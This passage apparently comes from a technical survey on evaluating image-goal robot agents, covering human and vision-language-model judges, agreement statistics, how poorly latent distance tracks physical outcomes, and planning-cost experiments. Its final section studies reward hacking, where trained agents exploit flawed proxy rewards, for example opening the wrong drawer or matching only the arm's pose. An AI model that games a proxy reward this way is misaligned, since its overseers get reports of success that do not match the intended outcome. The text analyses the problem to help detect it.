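A second camera at a right angle to the first would show the gap immediately. A person beside the robot can step sideways to look, so a judgement made in the room is more reliable than one based on the agent's video. *SafeStage* (2026), which tests whether robots act safely, compares its automatic labels with human labels on 240 videos. It treats the human labels as a check on visual consistency, not as an error-free physical reference, because brief contacts and small changes in geometry can be hard to see even in good video.

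### Making a verdict informative

People can also disagree about whether a robot succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the three co-authors who watched, two called this a failure and one called it a success. The criterion "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is too vague to resolve the disagreement, but adding that the cup must be upright on the table would resolve it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing such criteria before the evaluation. They want the designer of the behaviour to write them and someone else to apply them, because a second person is more likely to find gaps in the wording.

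When the goal is an image, the criteria must also specify which parts of the image count. For example, "the door is within 5° of the pictured angle, wherever the arm is" would be far more informative than "the agent reached the goal".

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the scorers wrote the rubric themselves, and a single scorer judged all the trials of a given task. This keeps the standard constant within a task, which makes comparisons between policies fairer. But the absolute scores depend on one person's standard, and the results don't show whether another person would have given the same scores.

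That paper did keep its evaluators from knowing which policy was running. This matters because a judge could otherwise favor one method in borderline cases. Suppose two agents are equally good and 10 of each agent's 50 runs are borderline. A judge who passes the new method's borderline runs and fails the old method's creates a 20-point gap in their success rates.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), an evaluator ran every policy once from each starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was which. Between runs, the evaluator restored the scene by matching the camera view to an overlaid picture. Each policy had 50 runs per task and condition.

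Blinding the judges is harder when the robot is still learning, because anyone in the room knows how long it has been training. But in the door experiment, success was judged only by the last state, so a team could photograph each last state from two angles, shuffle the photographs from both agents, and ask several people to judge them later.

Researchers who use several judges can also measure how often the judges agree. The TRI team asked people who had not run the evaluations to recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. Their answers differed from the original answers on 2.31% of success verdicts and 6.25% of all rubric questions. In PROVE, a second annotator matched the original verdict on 95.4% of 1,000 randomly chosen attempts.

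Raw agreement looks better when nearly every attempt has the same outcome. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If both judges pass 58% of attempts, c is 0.51, and 95.4% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.91. If both pass 95%, the same agreement gives only about 0.52. High agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes either. Two people who watch the same misleading video can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

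A rubric can also record partial progress. One of the pancake-flipping policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs. The rubric showed that the policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, and that most of its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. The 17% success rate alone would have suggested that the policy could do almost nothing.

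The TRI team turns such milestones into a score by dividing the number achieved by the total. For image-goal agents, this score can hide a failure to move the object, just as an average of hand and object error can. Suppose the four milestones are that the hand reaches the object, the object moves, the object ends in its pictured position, and the hand ends in its pictured pose. An agent that touches the object without moving it and then matches the pose scores 50%. Reporting each milestone separately would show that the agent never moved the object.

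### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can evaluate thousands of attempts for much less than people would cost, but researchers first have to check its evaluations against human ones.

*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a world model that generates robot videos, checked its judge on 100 clips of real robots, half of which showed successes. Lyu and colleagues used their 6,500 attempts to test both OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and their own method, PROVE. In PROVE, a smaller model writes down the conditions for success before it sees the outcome. It drafts them from the instruction, refines them using pictures of the initial scene and the target object, and refines them again using a computer-generated goal image. It then checks the conditions against 18 pictures from the last second of the attempt, taken from three camera views. The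 extra views help when a nearby gripper hides an object that the robot has already released.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR's judge | 10% | 34% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 14.50% | 13.42% | 86.12% |
| PROVE | 5.84% | 1.22% | 96.83% |
| PROVE, with the goal image also shown during the final check | 13.26% | 6.91% | 90.42% |

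The last row is a reason for caution about showing a judge the goal image and the final view side by side. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the generated image leads the judge to penalise valid alternatives and distracts it from the evidence. The effect could be smaller for image-goal agents, because a photograph of a real goal has no generation errors and matching it may be the whole task. Still, a judge could first turn the goal image into written conditions and then check only those.

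The two kinds of error affect a success rate differently. If a judge accepts a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes, an agent with a true success rate p receives a reported rate of

(1 − b) · p + a · (1 − p).

If an agent's true success rate is p, OSCAR's judge would report 0.10 + 0.56p. An agent that succeeds half of the time would appear to succeed in 38% of attempts, and a true gap of 10 percentage points between two agents would shrink to 5.6. *OSCAR* concludes that its judge under-reports success, but with these error rates, that holds only for agents that succeed in more than about 23% of attempts. An agent that always fails would still get 10%. The check used real videos, but the judge scores generated ones in the paper's experiments, so its error rates there could be different.

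Accuracy can also drop on unfamiliar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On 268 new episodes from the same model of robot, the fine-tuned model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. On 459 episodes from other labs and robots, its probability of scoring a random success above a random failure was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 before fine-tuning. A team with a new robot should therefore measure agreement on its own videos.

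Agreement between models can't replace that check, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes and agree on a wrong rating. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used three vision-language models to rate its videos, and based its success rates on the consensus of two that agreed moderately well. It also confirmed its main trend with other measures.

### When the judge and the reward share an encoder

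A vision-language model that judges success also has an image encoder, which may be the same one that guides the agent. V-JEPA 2-AC plans with the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. In a separate experiment, *V-JEPA 2* connects the same family of encoders to a language model to answer questions about videos. The paper doesn't use this combined model to judge robots, but another team easily could.

Suppose the judge J receives only the embedding e(s) of the final view. If a failed state s′ has the same embedding as a successful state s, then

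J(e(s′)) = J(e(s)).

The judge has to give s and s′ the same verdict, however capable its language model is. A planner that minimises latent distance can't distinguish the two states either, so the judge would miss exactly the failures that the planner misses.

The danger is smaller when the embedding contains the object's position but gives it little weight, as in the earlier example, where the puck counted for a tenth as much as the hand. A trained judge could still use the puck's position in the embedding to fail an agent that had left the puck behind. Higher-resolution images or a second view would also give the judge information the planner lacked.

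Two judges with different encoders may still not be independent if one was trained on the other's verdicts. Lyu and colleagues trained a faster judge, PROVE-Lite, entirely on PROVE's verdicts and used it as a reward for robot policies. They evaluated the resulting policies with PROVE so that the same model wouldn't provide both the reward and the evaluation. Policies trained on PROVE-Lite's yes-or-no verdicts succeeded in 54.58% of test attempts, compared with 52.00% for policies trained on the simulator's tests.

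However, PROVE-Lite may have learned some of PROVE's mistakes, and a policy that exploited those mistakes would score higher with both. The policies trained on the simulator's tests had no such advantage, so shared errors could account for part of the 2.58-point gap. PROVE accepted 5.84% of failures in the human comparison, but the policy it judged there had not trained on PROVE-Lite's verdicts. Human verdicts on a random sample of the new policies' attempts would show whether the error rate had risen. The sample would have to include attempts that both PROVE and PROVE-Lite passed, because reviewing only their disagreements can't reveal a mistake they share.

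## Testing the latent score against what actually happened

In a simulator, researchers can directly test how well latent distance tracks the real outcome. Success rates and human judgements don't show this because they measure the performance of the whole agent. One test is to put the scene into many known states and plot latent distance against physical distance. Another is to carry out the plans that a latent planner considered and check whether the plans with the best scores led to the best outcomes.

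### Latent distance against physical distance

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh compares latent distance with the actual distance between agent positions for LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, using the corrected model from the reproduction. The test needs no planner. Singh rendered recorded positions as images, encoded them, and compared the two distances for 7,140 pairs, the number of distinct pairs among 120 positions.

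| Physical distance (arena units) | Pairs | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 648 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 1,288 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 1,208 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 1,329 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 960 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 733 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 691 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 283 | 19.93 |

The overall correlation is 0.426. It is 0.668 among pairs less than 20 units apart, but below 0.2 in every band beyond that. The average latent distance levels off when pairs are about 80 units apart and declines beyond about 120.

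Final latent distance is therefore a poor measure of how badly an agent failed. Agents that stopped 30 and 200 units from the goal would have average latent distances of about 18.5 and 19.9, a difference of 8%. An agent that moved from 110 to 200 units away would, on average, lower its latent distance by about 4%, so a plot of it would show a slight improvement.

The planner uses the same distance. With goals 100 frames ahead, 37 of 50 episodes failed. In 26 of those failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it started, at a median of 1.41 times the original distance. The agent reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140.

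A 4% decline could still lead an agent astray, because the table averages over many pairs, while an agent pursues one goal at a time. You et al. mapped the latent cost for individual TwoRoom goals by placing the agent at every feasible point of a fine grid. The cost was low around each goal, but some regions far away also had a much lower cost than their surroundings. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in one region for the rest of the run. For one of the goals, the rank correlation between the cost and the length of the shortest walkable route was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole arena. On Reacher, Cube and Push-T, the median cost also rose with physical distance only over a short range and then flattened out.

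Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, link recorded frames into a graph in which one hop is roughly five time steps of movement. For a state a given number of hops from a goal, they compare two neighbouring states and count how often the one closer to the goal also has the smaller latent distance. Guessing would be right half the time. On PointMaze-Medium, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, LeWorldModel's latent distance correctly identifies the closer state 99% of the time at one hop from the goal and 59% at six. On TwoRoom, it is no better than guessing at six hops.

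Sakib and colleagues repeated the test on the maze with six ways of representing an image, including DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and raw pixels. At six hops, all six were right 52% to 65% of the time. Accuracy declined about as fast with raw pixels as with the trained encoders, so the researchers attribute the decline to comparing whole images across walls and corridors rather than to any particular encoder. Longer training hardly helped. On a larger maze, LeWorldModel's accuracy at six hops rose from 55% after one epoch to 57% after ten.

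On Push-T the accuracy falls more slowly, to 74% at six hops. But for goals 150 steps ahead, latent distance ordered the block's own progress correctly only 54% of the time. A curve that combines the errors of the hand and the object can therefore hide poor results for the object, as a combined success test can.

### Changing only the planning cost

A weak relation between the two distances doesn't prove that the distance makes planning fail. The embedding might have lost the agent's position, or the predictor might go wrong over long plans. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* checks both possibilities. Singh fitted a linear probe, a regression from embedding to position, on 350 rendered positions. On 150 other positions, the probe had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units, so the embedding does contain the position. The predictor also worked over longer plans than the planner uses.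 The planner looks 25 steps ahead, and at 75 steps the predictor's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

Singh then replaced the planning cost and left the encoder, the predictor and the search unchanged. One new cost uses the probe to decode a position from each embedding and measures the distance between the two positions. The other is a temporal distance, a predicted number of steps like LEXA's, learned from recorded frames without position labels.

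| Planning cost | Goals reached, 100 frames ahead |
|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Distance between decoded positions | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Predicted number of steps | 49 of 50 (98%) |

Changing only the cost gives much better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the episodes and every other part of the agent stayed the same. With the step-predicting cost, the agent solved 37 episodes that it had failed with latent distance, and failed only one that it had solved. A new cost could not have helped if the far goals had been impossible within the step budget or if the predictor had been too inaccurate to plan with. When the budget was cut from 150 steps to 50, the success rate was 92% with the new cost and 20% with latent distance.

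Singh also makes a weaker, correlational argument. Four trained models rank in the same order by success on the far goals as by the rank correlation between latent and physical distance. But the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the models also differ in how Singh and the original team trained them.

Planning worked best when it minimised the predicted step count, even though that count correlates with true distance at 0.82, compared with 0.99 for distances between decoded positions. Straight-line distance ignores the wall between the rooms. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the predicted step count was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. Planning requires an estimate of how much movement remains, whereas readers of a results table usually want to know how far from its goal the agent ended, so a distance that works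 well for one purpose can work badly for the other.

Like the reproduction, the experiment covers one environment and one training run per model, and the size of the gain depended on the model. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the planner reached 14% of the far goals using latent distance, 70% using decoded positions and only 34% using the learned step count. Singh attributes this reversal to the released model's less accurate predictor. On that model, a step count learned from real frames was off by an average of 10.4 frames for real embeddings and 18.0 for the predicted ones the planner has to score. On Singh's own model, the error rose only from 12.5 to 12.9. Training the step-count network on predicted embeddings as well closed most of the released model's gap, and the 34% already includes this correction.

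Both replacements still beat latent distance on the released weights, so the distance caused some of the failures there too. The number is harder to determine because each replacement has its own errors. The decoded-position cost also needs true positions to fit the probe, so its results of 88% and 70% are useful for diagnosis but don't measure what an agent could do from images alone.

You et al. tested the cost without prediction error by running each candidate plan in the simulator and encoding the frame it led to. On TwoRoom with goals 75 steps ahead, planning with latent distance solved 19 of 100 episodes, and planning with their cost based on paths through the training data solved all 100. To check whether the path cost helped merely by keeping plans close to familiar data, they also tested a version with the same data points but straight-line distances between them. With the learned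 predictor, this version reached 41% at the same offset, compared with 95% for the path cost. On Push-T, even the path cost with exact predictions solved only 36% of goals 100 steps ahead, so other obstacles remain.

#### When true distances fail as well

A planner can fail to reach a distant goal for reasons other than its encoder. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator as its predictor and scored its plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead on 16 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in 41% when the target was twenty steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at twenty steps.

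The planner used no embeddings, so better ones could not have improved the 41%. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that progress sometimes requires a detour that can at first take the scene farther from the target, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp. When the target lies well beyond the end of the plan, good and bad plans can also end about equally far from it. Nair and colleagues suspected a similar problem in RIG's oracle.

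Sakib and colleagues show on Meta-World that a latent cost can be useful to an agent even if it fails completely on distant goals. They planned with exact simulator dynamics and the released latent cost from Terver and colleagues' model. When the planner aimed at the final goal image, it solved none of the 72 episodes that involved an object. When it aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, it solved 65 of the 72. The nearby frames also contain information about the route, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of distance alone.

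### Executing the candidate plans

A distance curve compares states from all over the environment, but by the end of a search, a planner has to choose among plans that may lead to nearly the same place. Zhang and Li tested this choice in two released models, DINO-WM and the tuned JEPA-WM from Terver and colleagues. They ran both models on PointMaze, Push-T and a two-room navigation task called Wall, and only JEPA-WM on a MetaWorld task in which a robot arm reaches a point beyond a wall.

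Each task had 144 episodes. At the planner's first decision in an episode, Zhang and Li collected four sets of 64 candidate action sequences. One set came from the last round of the planner's search and another from the first round. The remaining two came from recorded data and from simple hand-built patterns, such as holding one action throughout. They then executed every candidate from the same starting state and recorded where it ended. (Two hand-built candidates on Wall had no valid outcome because of a fault in the simulator.)

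For each outcome they computed a true cost J, the distance used by the task's success test divided by its tolerance. A candidate with J below 1 passes the test. Normalised regret then compares the true cost of the top-scored candidate, the one with the smallest latent distance, with the best true cost available:

NR = Σ (J_top − J_best) / Σ (J_mean − J_best).

The sums run over episodes, and J_mean is the average true cost of an episode's candidates, which is the expected true cost of a random pick. An NR of 0 means the top-scored candidate was always the best one, an NR of 1 means it was no better than a random pick on average, and an NR above 1 means it was worse.

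Suppose a planner has three candidates:

| Candidate | Latent score | True cost J | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 1.4 | Misses the goal |
| B | 0.63 | 0.6 | Reaches the goal |
| C | 0.90 | 2.5 | Misses the goal |

Candidate A has the best score, but its true cost is 0.8 higher than B's. The mean true cost is 1.5, so a random pick would on average have a true cost 0.9 higher than B's. The normalised regret is therefore 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, which means that choosing A is hardly better than picking at random, even though the score correctly put C last. Zhang and Li found a similar mistake in a real PointMaze search, where the top-scored candidate had a latent distance of 0.614 and missed the goal, while another, at 0.627, reached it.

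A top-scored candidate can reach the goal even when its regret is higher than a random pick's. Suppose a second episode has true costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the top-scored candidate is the worst of the three. It still reaches the goal, but its regret is 0.2, against 0.1 on average for a random pick. Over both episodes, NR is (0.8 + 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1. Zhang and Li therefore also report how often the top-scored candidate succeeds and how often at least one candidate does, which they call coverage.

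These are the normalised regrets for JEPA-WM:

| Task | Last search round | First search round | Recorded actions | Hand-built actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, picking by latent distance beat picking at random in every set of candidates from a small five-round search, and DINO-WM gave similar results. Latent distance did worst in the last round. By then the search has dropped the candidates with poor scores, so those that remain differ mainly in ways that latent distance captures badly. On PointMaze, the last round contained a successful candidate in 130 of the 144 episodes, and the top-scored candidate was successful in 81.

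On MetaWorld, latent distance couldn't distinguish between the planner's final candidates, and when used to choose among recorded action sequences, it did clearly worse than random choice. In 26% of the episodes, at least one recorded sequence reached the goal, but the top-scored one never did.

The result also depends on which candidates researchers test and how they define the true cost. In a separate analysis of Push-T, Zhang and Li used scripted pushes and judged each one by the largest share of the target area the block covered at any point. The top-scored candidate was the best one in 2.4% of cases, compared with 5.8% expected from a random ranking. They changed the candidates and the cost together, so it isn't clear which change made the score look so much worse.

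### Two controls for the score

To separate the predictor's errors from those of the encoder and the distance, Zhang and Li encoded the view each candidate actually produced and scored that embedding instead of the predicted one. Any drop in regret is due to prediction error, and any regret that remains comes from the encoder and the distance.

They also scored the real views against the previous episode's goal. If latent distance measures closeness to a particular goal, using the wrong goal should ruin the ranking. Both controls appear below for JEPA-WM's last search round.

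| Task | Predicted outcome | Observed outcome | Observed outcome, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On PointMaze, nearly all of the regret disappears when the latent distance is calculated from real outcomes instead of predicted ones. The distance ranks the real outcomes almost perfectly, so nearly all of the regret came from prediction errors. On Push-T, the regret hardly changes, so the planner would still choose badly among its final candidates even with a perfect predictor.

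The 0.06 is compatible with the evidence that latent distance stops indicating direction after a few hops, because the planner's final PointMaze candidates often end near the goal, where the distance works well. The figure may also overstate what the image encoder contributes, because Zhang and Li's score includes a small term for proprioception. Sakib and colleagues point out that this term gives DINO-WM the agent's true coordinates on a larger maze, where removing it cut success from 100% to 70%.

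With the wrong goal, the ranking on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall became no better than random or worse, as it should if the score depends on the goal. On other sets of candidates, the ranking stayed surprisingly good. For the hand-built actions on Push-T, the normalised regret was 0.36 with the right goal and 0.38 with the wrong one, so almost none of the score's advantage over a random pick depended on the goal. This is probably because some hand-built actions end far from any plausible goal, and a score can beat a random pick just by ranking those last.

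In another test with scripted candidates, on MetaWorld, the latent distance applied to observed outcomes picked a best candidate in 55% of 100 cases with the right goal and in 58% with another episode's goal. Over the full set of 750 cases, the best candidate was usually the same one, the largest possible movement in one particular direction. Swapping the goal shows how much of a result can be achieved without the right goal, much as a random-action control shows how much of a success rate can be achieved by acting at random.

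### Why success can stay high with a weak score

Zhang and Li ran the planner on PointMaze with a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates) and with the released settings (30 rounds of 300). The percentages below are for JEPA-WM over the same 144 episodes.

| What reaches the goal | Small search | Released search |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, when it replans every five steps | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| The agent, when it follows a single plan | 61.8% | 77.1% |
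| At least one candidate in the single plan's last round | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The top-scored candidate in that round | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| A random candidate in that round | 34.0% | 76.9% |

After the released search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one from the same round, so the 91.0% alone doesn't show that latent distance is good at picking plans. This was true even in the 82 episodes where some final candidates reached the goal and others didn't. In those episodes, the top-scored candidate succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a random one.

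The score is still useful, because even a random final candidate is much better than a random plan. In the first round of the small search, only about 10% of candidates reached the goal. The share was 34% after five small rounds and 77% after the full search, which used latent distance at each round to choose which candidates to keep. By the end, the search has already used the information that the distance provides.

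Replanning from a new picture then corrects some of the remaining mistakes. With the released search, it added 14 percentage points on PointMaze but less than one on Push-T (67.4% to 68.1%). That fits the observed-outcome control, since a new picture can correct a wrong prediction but not a distance that poorly reflects what the picture shows.

With the small search, replanning raised success on Push-T from 12.5% to 36.1%, but an agent that replans also searches six times per episode. When Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same total number of candidates, it succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, so the gain came from the extra search, not from the new pictures.

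A model can also reach nearby goals when its latent distance is poor. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trained LeWorldModel in four small environments where some events are irreversible, such as tipping over a cup. It reached goals three steps away in 96% to 100% of trials, although its latent distances were almost useless for telling irreversible events from ordinary ones. Hu argues that a short search with a good predictor can reach such goals in almost any embedding that hasn't collapsed.

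When goals were 40 steps away, LeWorldModel failed in 54% of trials with the cup and 42% on a grid with cliffs, even with predictions that followed the true physics. Hu's environments have only 32-pixel images and five actions, and Hu uses them to promote a rival training method. But the finding that exact predictions aren't enough to reach distant goals reliably agrees with what You and colleagues found on TwoRoom.

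More search only partly makes up for a flawed latent distance. You et al. gave the planner four times as many candidates at the longest offsets on their four tasks, and success with latent distance rose by at most 3.2 percentage points. On PointMaze-Medium with goals 200 steps ahead, Sakib et al. doubled the length of LeWorldModel's plans and more than tripled the number of candidates, but success rose only from 13% to 28%. With the standard search, only 48% of the agent's decisions in that setting moved it closer to the goal.

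These results are compatible with Zhang and Li's. In their PointMaze, Push-T and Wall episodes, a single plan covers all 30 steps, so a search can often find plans that end near the goal, where latent distance is still informative. When no plan gets that close, a larger search only produces more candidates that latent distance can't rank.

### When a better ranking doesn't help

Ranking candidates offline can't replace measuring the success rate, even though a high success rate can hide a poor ranking. Zhang and Li trained a new scorer for PointMaze that estimates how many frames separate two views. On fixed sets of candidates, it roughly halved the regret of the top pick, from 2.64 to 1.33. But successes fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes when they used it to choose among the planner's candidates, and to 21 when they used it to guide the whole search.

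The offline test measured the ball's velocity as well as its position, while the success test measures only position. Across the two ways of using the scorer, the original scorer's plan succeeded and the new scorer's plan failed in 28 cases. In 25 of them, the new scorer's plan ended closer to the goal when velocity was included in the distance.

Sakib and colleagues report a larger reversal on Push-T. They compared You and colleagues' path cost with their own method, which aims the planner at recorded frames a short way along a route to the goal. The path cost ordered the block's progress correctly 71.5% of the time, against 64.9% for their method. But with goals 150 steps ahead, it succeeded in 11% of episodes, against 71% for theirs. Two-thirds of the hops in the path cost's routes moved the block by more than 15 pixels, often with no recorded push that could do so. The path cost could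 correctly rank one arrangement as closer to the goal even when there was no practical way to get there. Sakib and colleagues ran their own version of You and colleagues' method, but checked that it came within 9 points of the published results.

Executing dozens of plans from exactly the same state requires a simulator, so the test isn't practical on a physical robot. Alrasheed and colleagues instead used 2,958 recorded episodes from BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot data. They took a later frame of the recording as the target and checked whether the robot's actual action sequence scored better than random alternatives. The recorded sequence reliably beat at least 90% of the alternatives only when the target was at most five steps ahead, and with some encoders it didn't do so even at one step. The released V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions at one step but was close to chance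 at ten.

Nobody executed the alternatives, so some of them might have worked as well as the recorded actions or better, and the test would have counted a good score for those as an error. Random actions are also easy to distinguish from an expert's. In simulation, all five encoders that Alrasheed and colleagues tested ranked the expert's actions almost perfectly against random ones when the plan was long enough to reach the target. Differences between the encoders appeared only when the alternatives were slightly altered copies of the expert's actions.

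## Reporting that exposes agents which only match the embedding

Executing dozens of candidate plans shows how well latent distance ranks them, but an ordinary evaluation can reveal false positives with far less work. For every test episode, the evaluator records whether the final latent distance is below a threshold and whether the agent achieved the outcome. Suppose 100 episodes turn out like this:

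| | Outcome achieved | Outcome not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the latent threshold | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Fails the latent threshold | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 80 episodes that pass the threshold, 25 (31%) are false positives. The agent also achieves the outcome in 5 of the other 20, so its true success rate is 60%.

If a paper reports only that 80% of 100 episodes succeeded by latent distance and 60% by object error, the number of false positives could be anywhere from 20 to 40. Equal rates don't rule out false positives either, since there could be anywhere from 0 to 40 if both rates were 60%. Averaging latent distance and object error separately has the same problem, because the averages don't show whether the episodes with low latent distance are the ones with low error.

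Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. In *AnyImageNav* (2026), a robot navigates to the place shown in a goal image and accepts a place when a confidence score from geometric matching exceeds a threshold. Of the 174 failures, 15.0% came from accepting the wrong place, often one with the same furniture or decoration as the goal. In 7.5%, the robot reached the right area but the score stayed too low. In another 31.6%, the robot passed the check near the goal but estimated the goal's pose inaccurately. Nearly half of the failures had therefore passed the check.

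### Setting the latent threshold

An evaluator who adjusts the threshold ε after seeing the test episodes can easily find a value that happens to separate them well. Choosing ε so that exactly 60 episodes pass would make the two success rates agree, but it might not remove the false positives.

The threshold should therefore come from separate episodes, with different goals, produced by trained agents, because random behaviour rarely reaches the misleading states that trained agents learn to reach. With the encoder frozen, the evaluator can set the threshold by a rule chosen in advance, such as the smallest ε that passes 90% of the episodes in which the agent achieved the outcome.

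A stricter threshold usually misses more real successes. If a smaller ε passed 40 of the 100 test episodes, 35 of them correctly, the share of passes that were false would fall from 31% to 12.5%, but the latent test would miss 25 of the 60 true successes instead of 5. Publishing the table for several thresholds lets readers see this trade-off.

*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* followed part of this procedure for its warning sign, a jump in the planner's estimated cost after it sees the real result. The researchers chose the cut-off from LeWorldModel's results on one seed and kept it fixed for the other two seeds and for their own model, SALT, but they also included that first seed in their results. SALT failed in 9 of 150 episodes and LeWorldModel in 52. The warning sign missed 6 of SALT's 9 failures and 17 of LeWorldModel's 52. Nine failures are too few to establish a trend, but a better agent's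 remaining failures may be harder to detect.

### Return and error on one training axis

The table covers only one version of an agent. To see how false positives develop during training, researchers can test each saved checkpoint on the same goals and plot its latent return, hand error and object error against training steps. The hypothetical numbers below are for the earlier encoder that gives the puck a tenth of the hand's weight.

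| Training steps | Latent return | Final latent distance | Hand error | Puck error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 20.0 | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 50,000 | −600 | 8.0 | 8 cm | 6 cm |
| 100,000 | −400 | 4.0 | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 200,000 | −200 | 1.3 | 1 cm | 9 cm |

Between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the latent return improves while the puck error more than doubles. The agent places its hand more accurately but has largely stopped pushing the puck. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by latent return would pick the last one, although the one before it leaves the puck much closer to its goal.

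A divergence like this can have other causes. It can appear because the encoder kept learning, unless a single frozen version encodes all the saved images. A few very large errors can also raise the average, and a two-by-two table for each checkpoint would help to show whether they did.

The same comparison works within an episode. Florensa and colleagues plot their learned measure, pixel distance and true position side by side along a successful run. Plotting a false positive the same way would show when the latent distance and the true distance began to diverge. Du and colleagues average their latent curves over many episodes, but they hold each episode's latent value constant once it succeeds, so the curves can't show whether the agent later drifts away from the goal.

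### Proxy rewards and failures that rise with success

Latent distance is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Skalse and colleagues (2022) for the point that optimising a proxy can lead away from the intended outcome, and Pan and colleagues (2022) for the finding that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more effectively. Gao and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in language models, where a trusted measure declines while the proxy is still being optimised. None of these three earlier works is about image goals, but the last two rows of the training table show the same pattern.

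Luo and colleagues found a failure that this pattern doesn't reveal. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. A wrong-object failure meant that the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows:

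| Reward used in training | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A plot of true success would have shown steady improvement under all three rewards. The difference also appeared on a physical robot, in 120 trials per reward. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials and those trained on task completion in 10.0%, although their success rates were similar (17.5% and 20.0%).

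The explanation applies to training that penalises an agent for moving away from its initial policy. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an episode τ and r(τ) is its reward, the best policy under the penalty gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β),

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average over all episodes. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

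We can apply this to the image-goal agent in the puck example. Suppose its reward is the negative final latent distance and that, before training, it solves 15% of episodes, matches only the hand in 15%, and does neither in 70%.

| Outcome | Reward | Before training | 1/β = 0.1 | 1/β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck and hand in place | 0 | 15% | 39% | 73% |
| Only the hand in place | −1 | 15% | 36% | 27% |
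| Neither in place | −20 | 70% | 25% | 0% |

With weak optimisation, successes and false positives both more than double, because both score far better than the failures they replace. Stronger optimisation starts to favour real successes, but 27% of episodes are still false positives. The formula is only a rough guide to image-goal agents, because RIG has no penalty of this kind and training can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

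High overall accuracy can hide a flaw in the reward. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer run only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure was high because wrong-drawer runs made up only 17% of the failures and the rest were easy to recognise. The "outcome not achieved" column of a two-by-two table should therefore separate agents that matched the arm from those that did nothing useful.

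Luo and colleagues turn their explanation into a test that researchers can run before training. They label one set of the initial policy's runs and check whether the reward model scores wrong-object failures higher, on average, than the runs those failures could replace. The test predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. An image-goal version would compare the latent reward of hand-only episodes with the average. All their experiments used written instructions, so they don't establish that the test would work as well with image goals. The closest image-goal evidence is Yu and colleagues' rope experiment, where one learned distance fell to about zero although the gripper never touched the rope.

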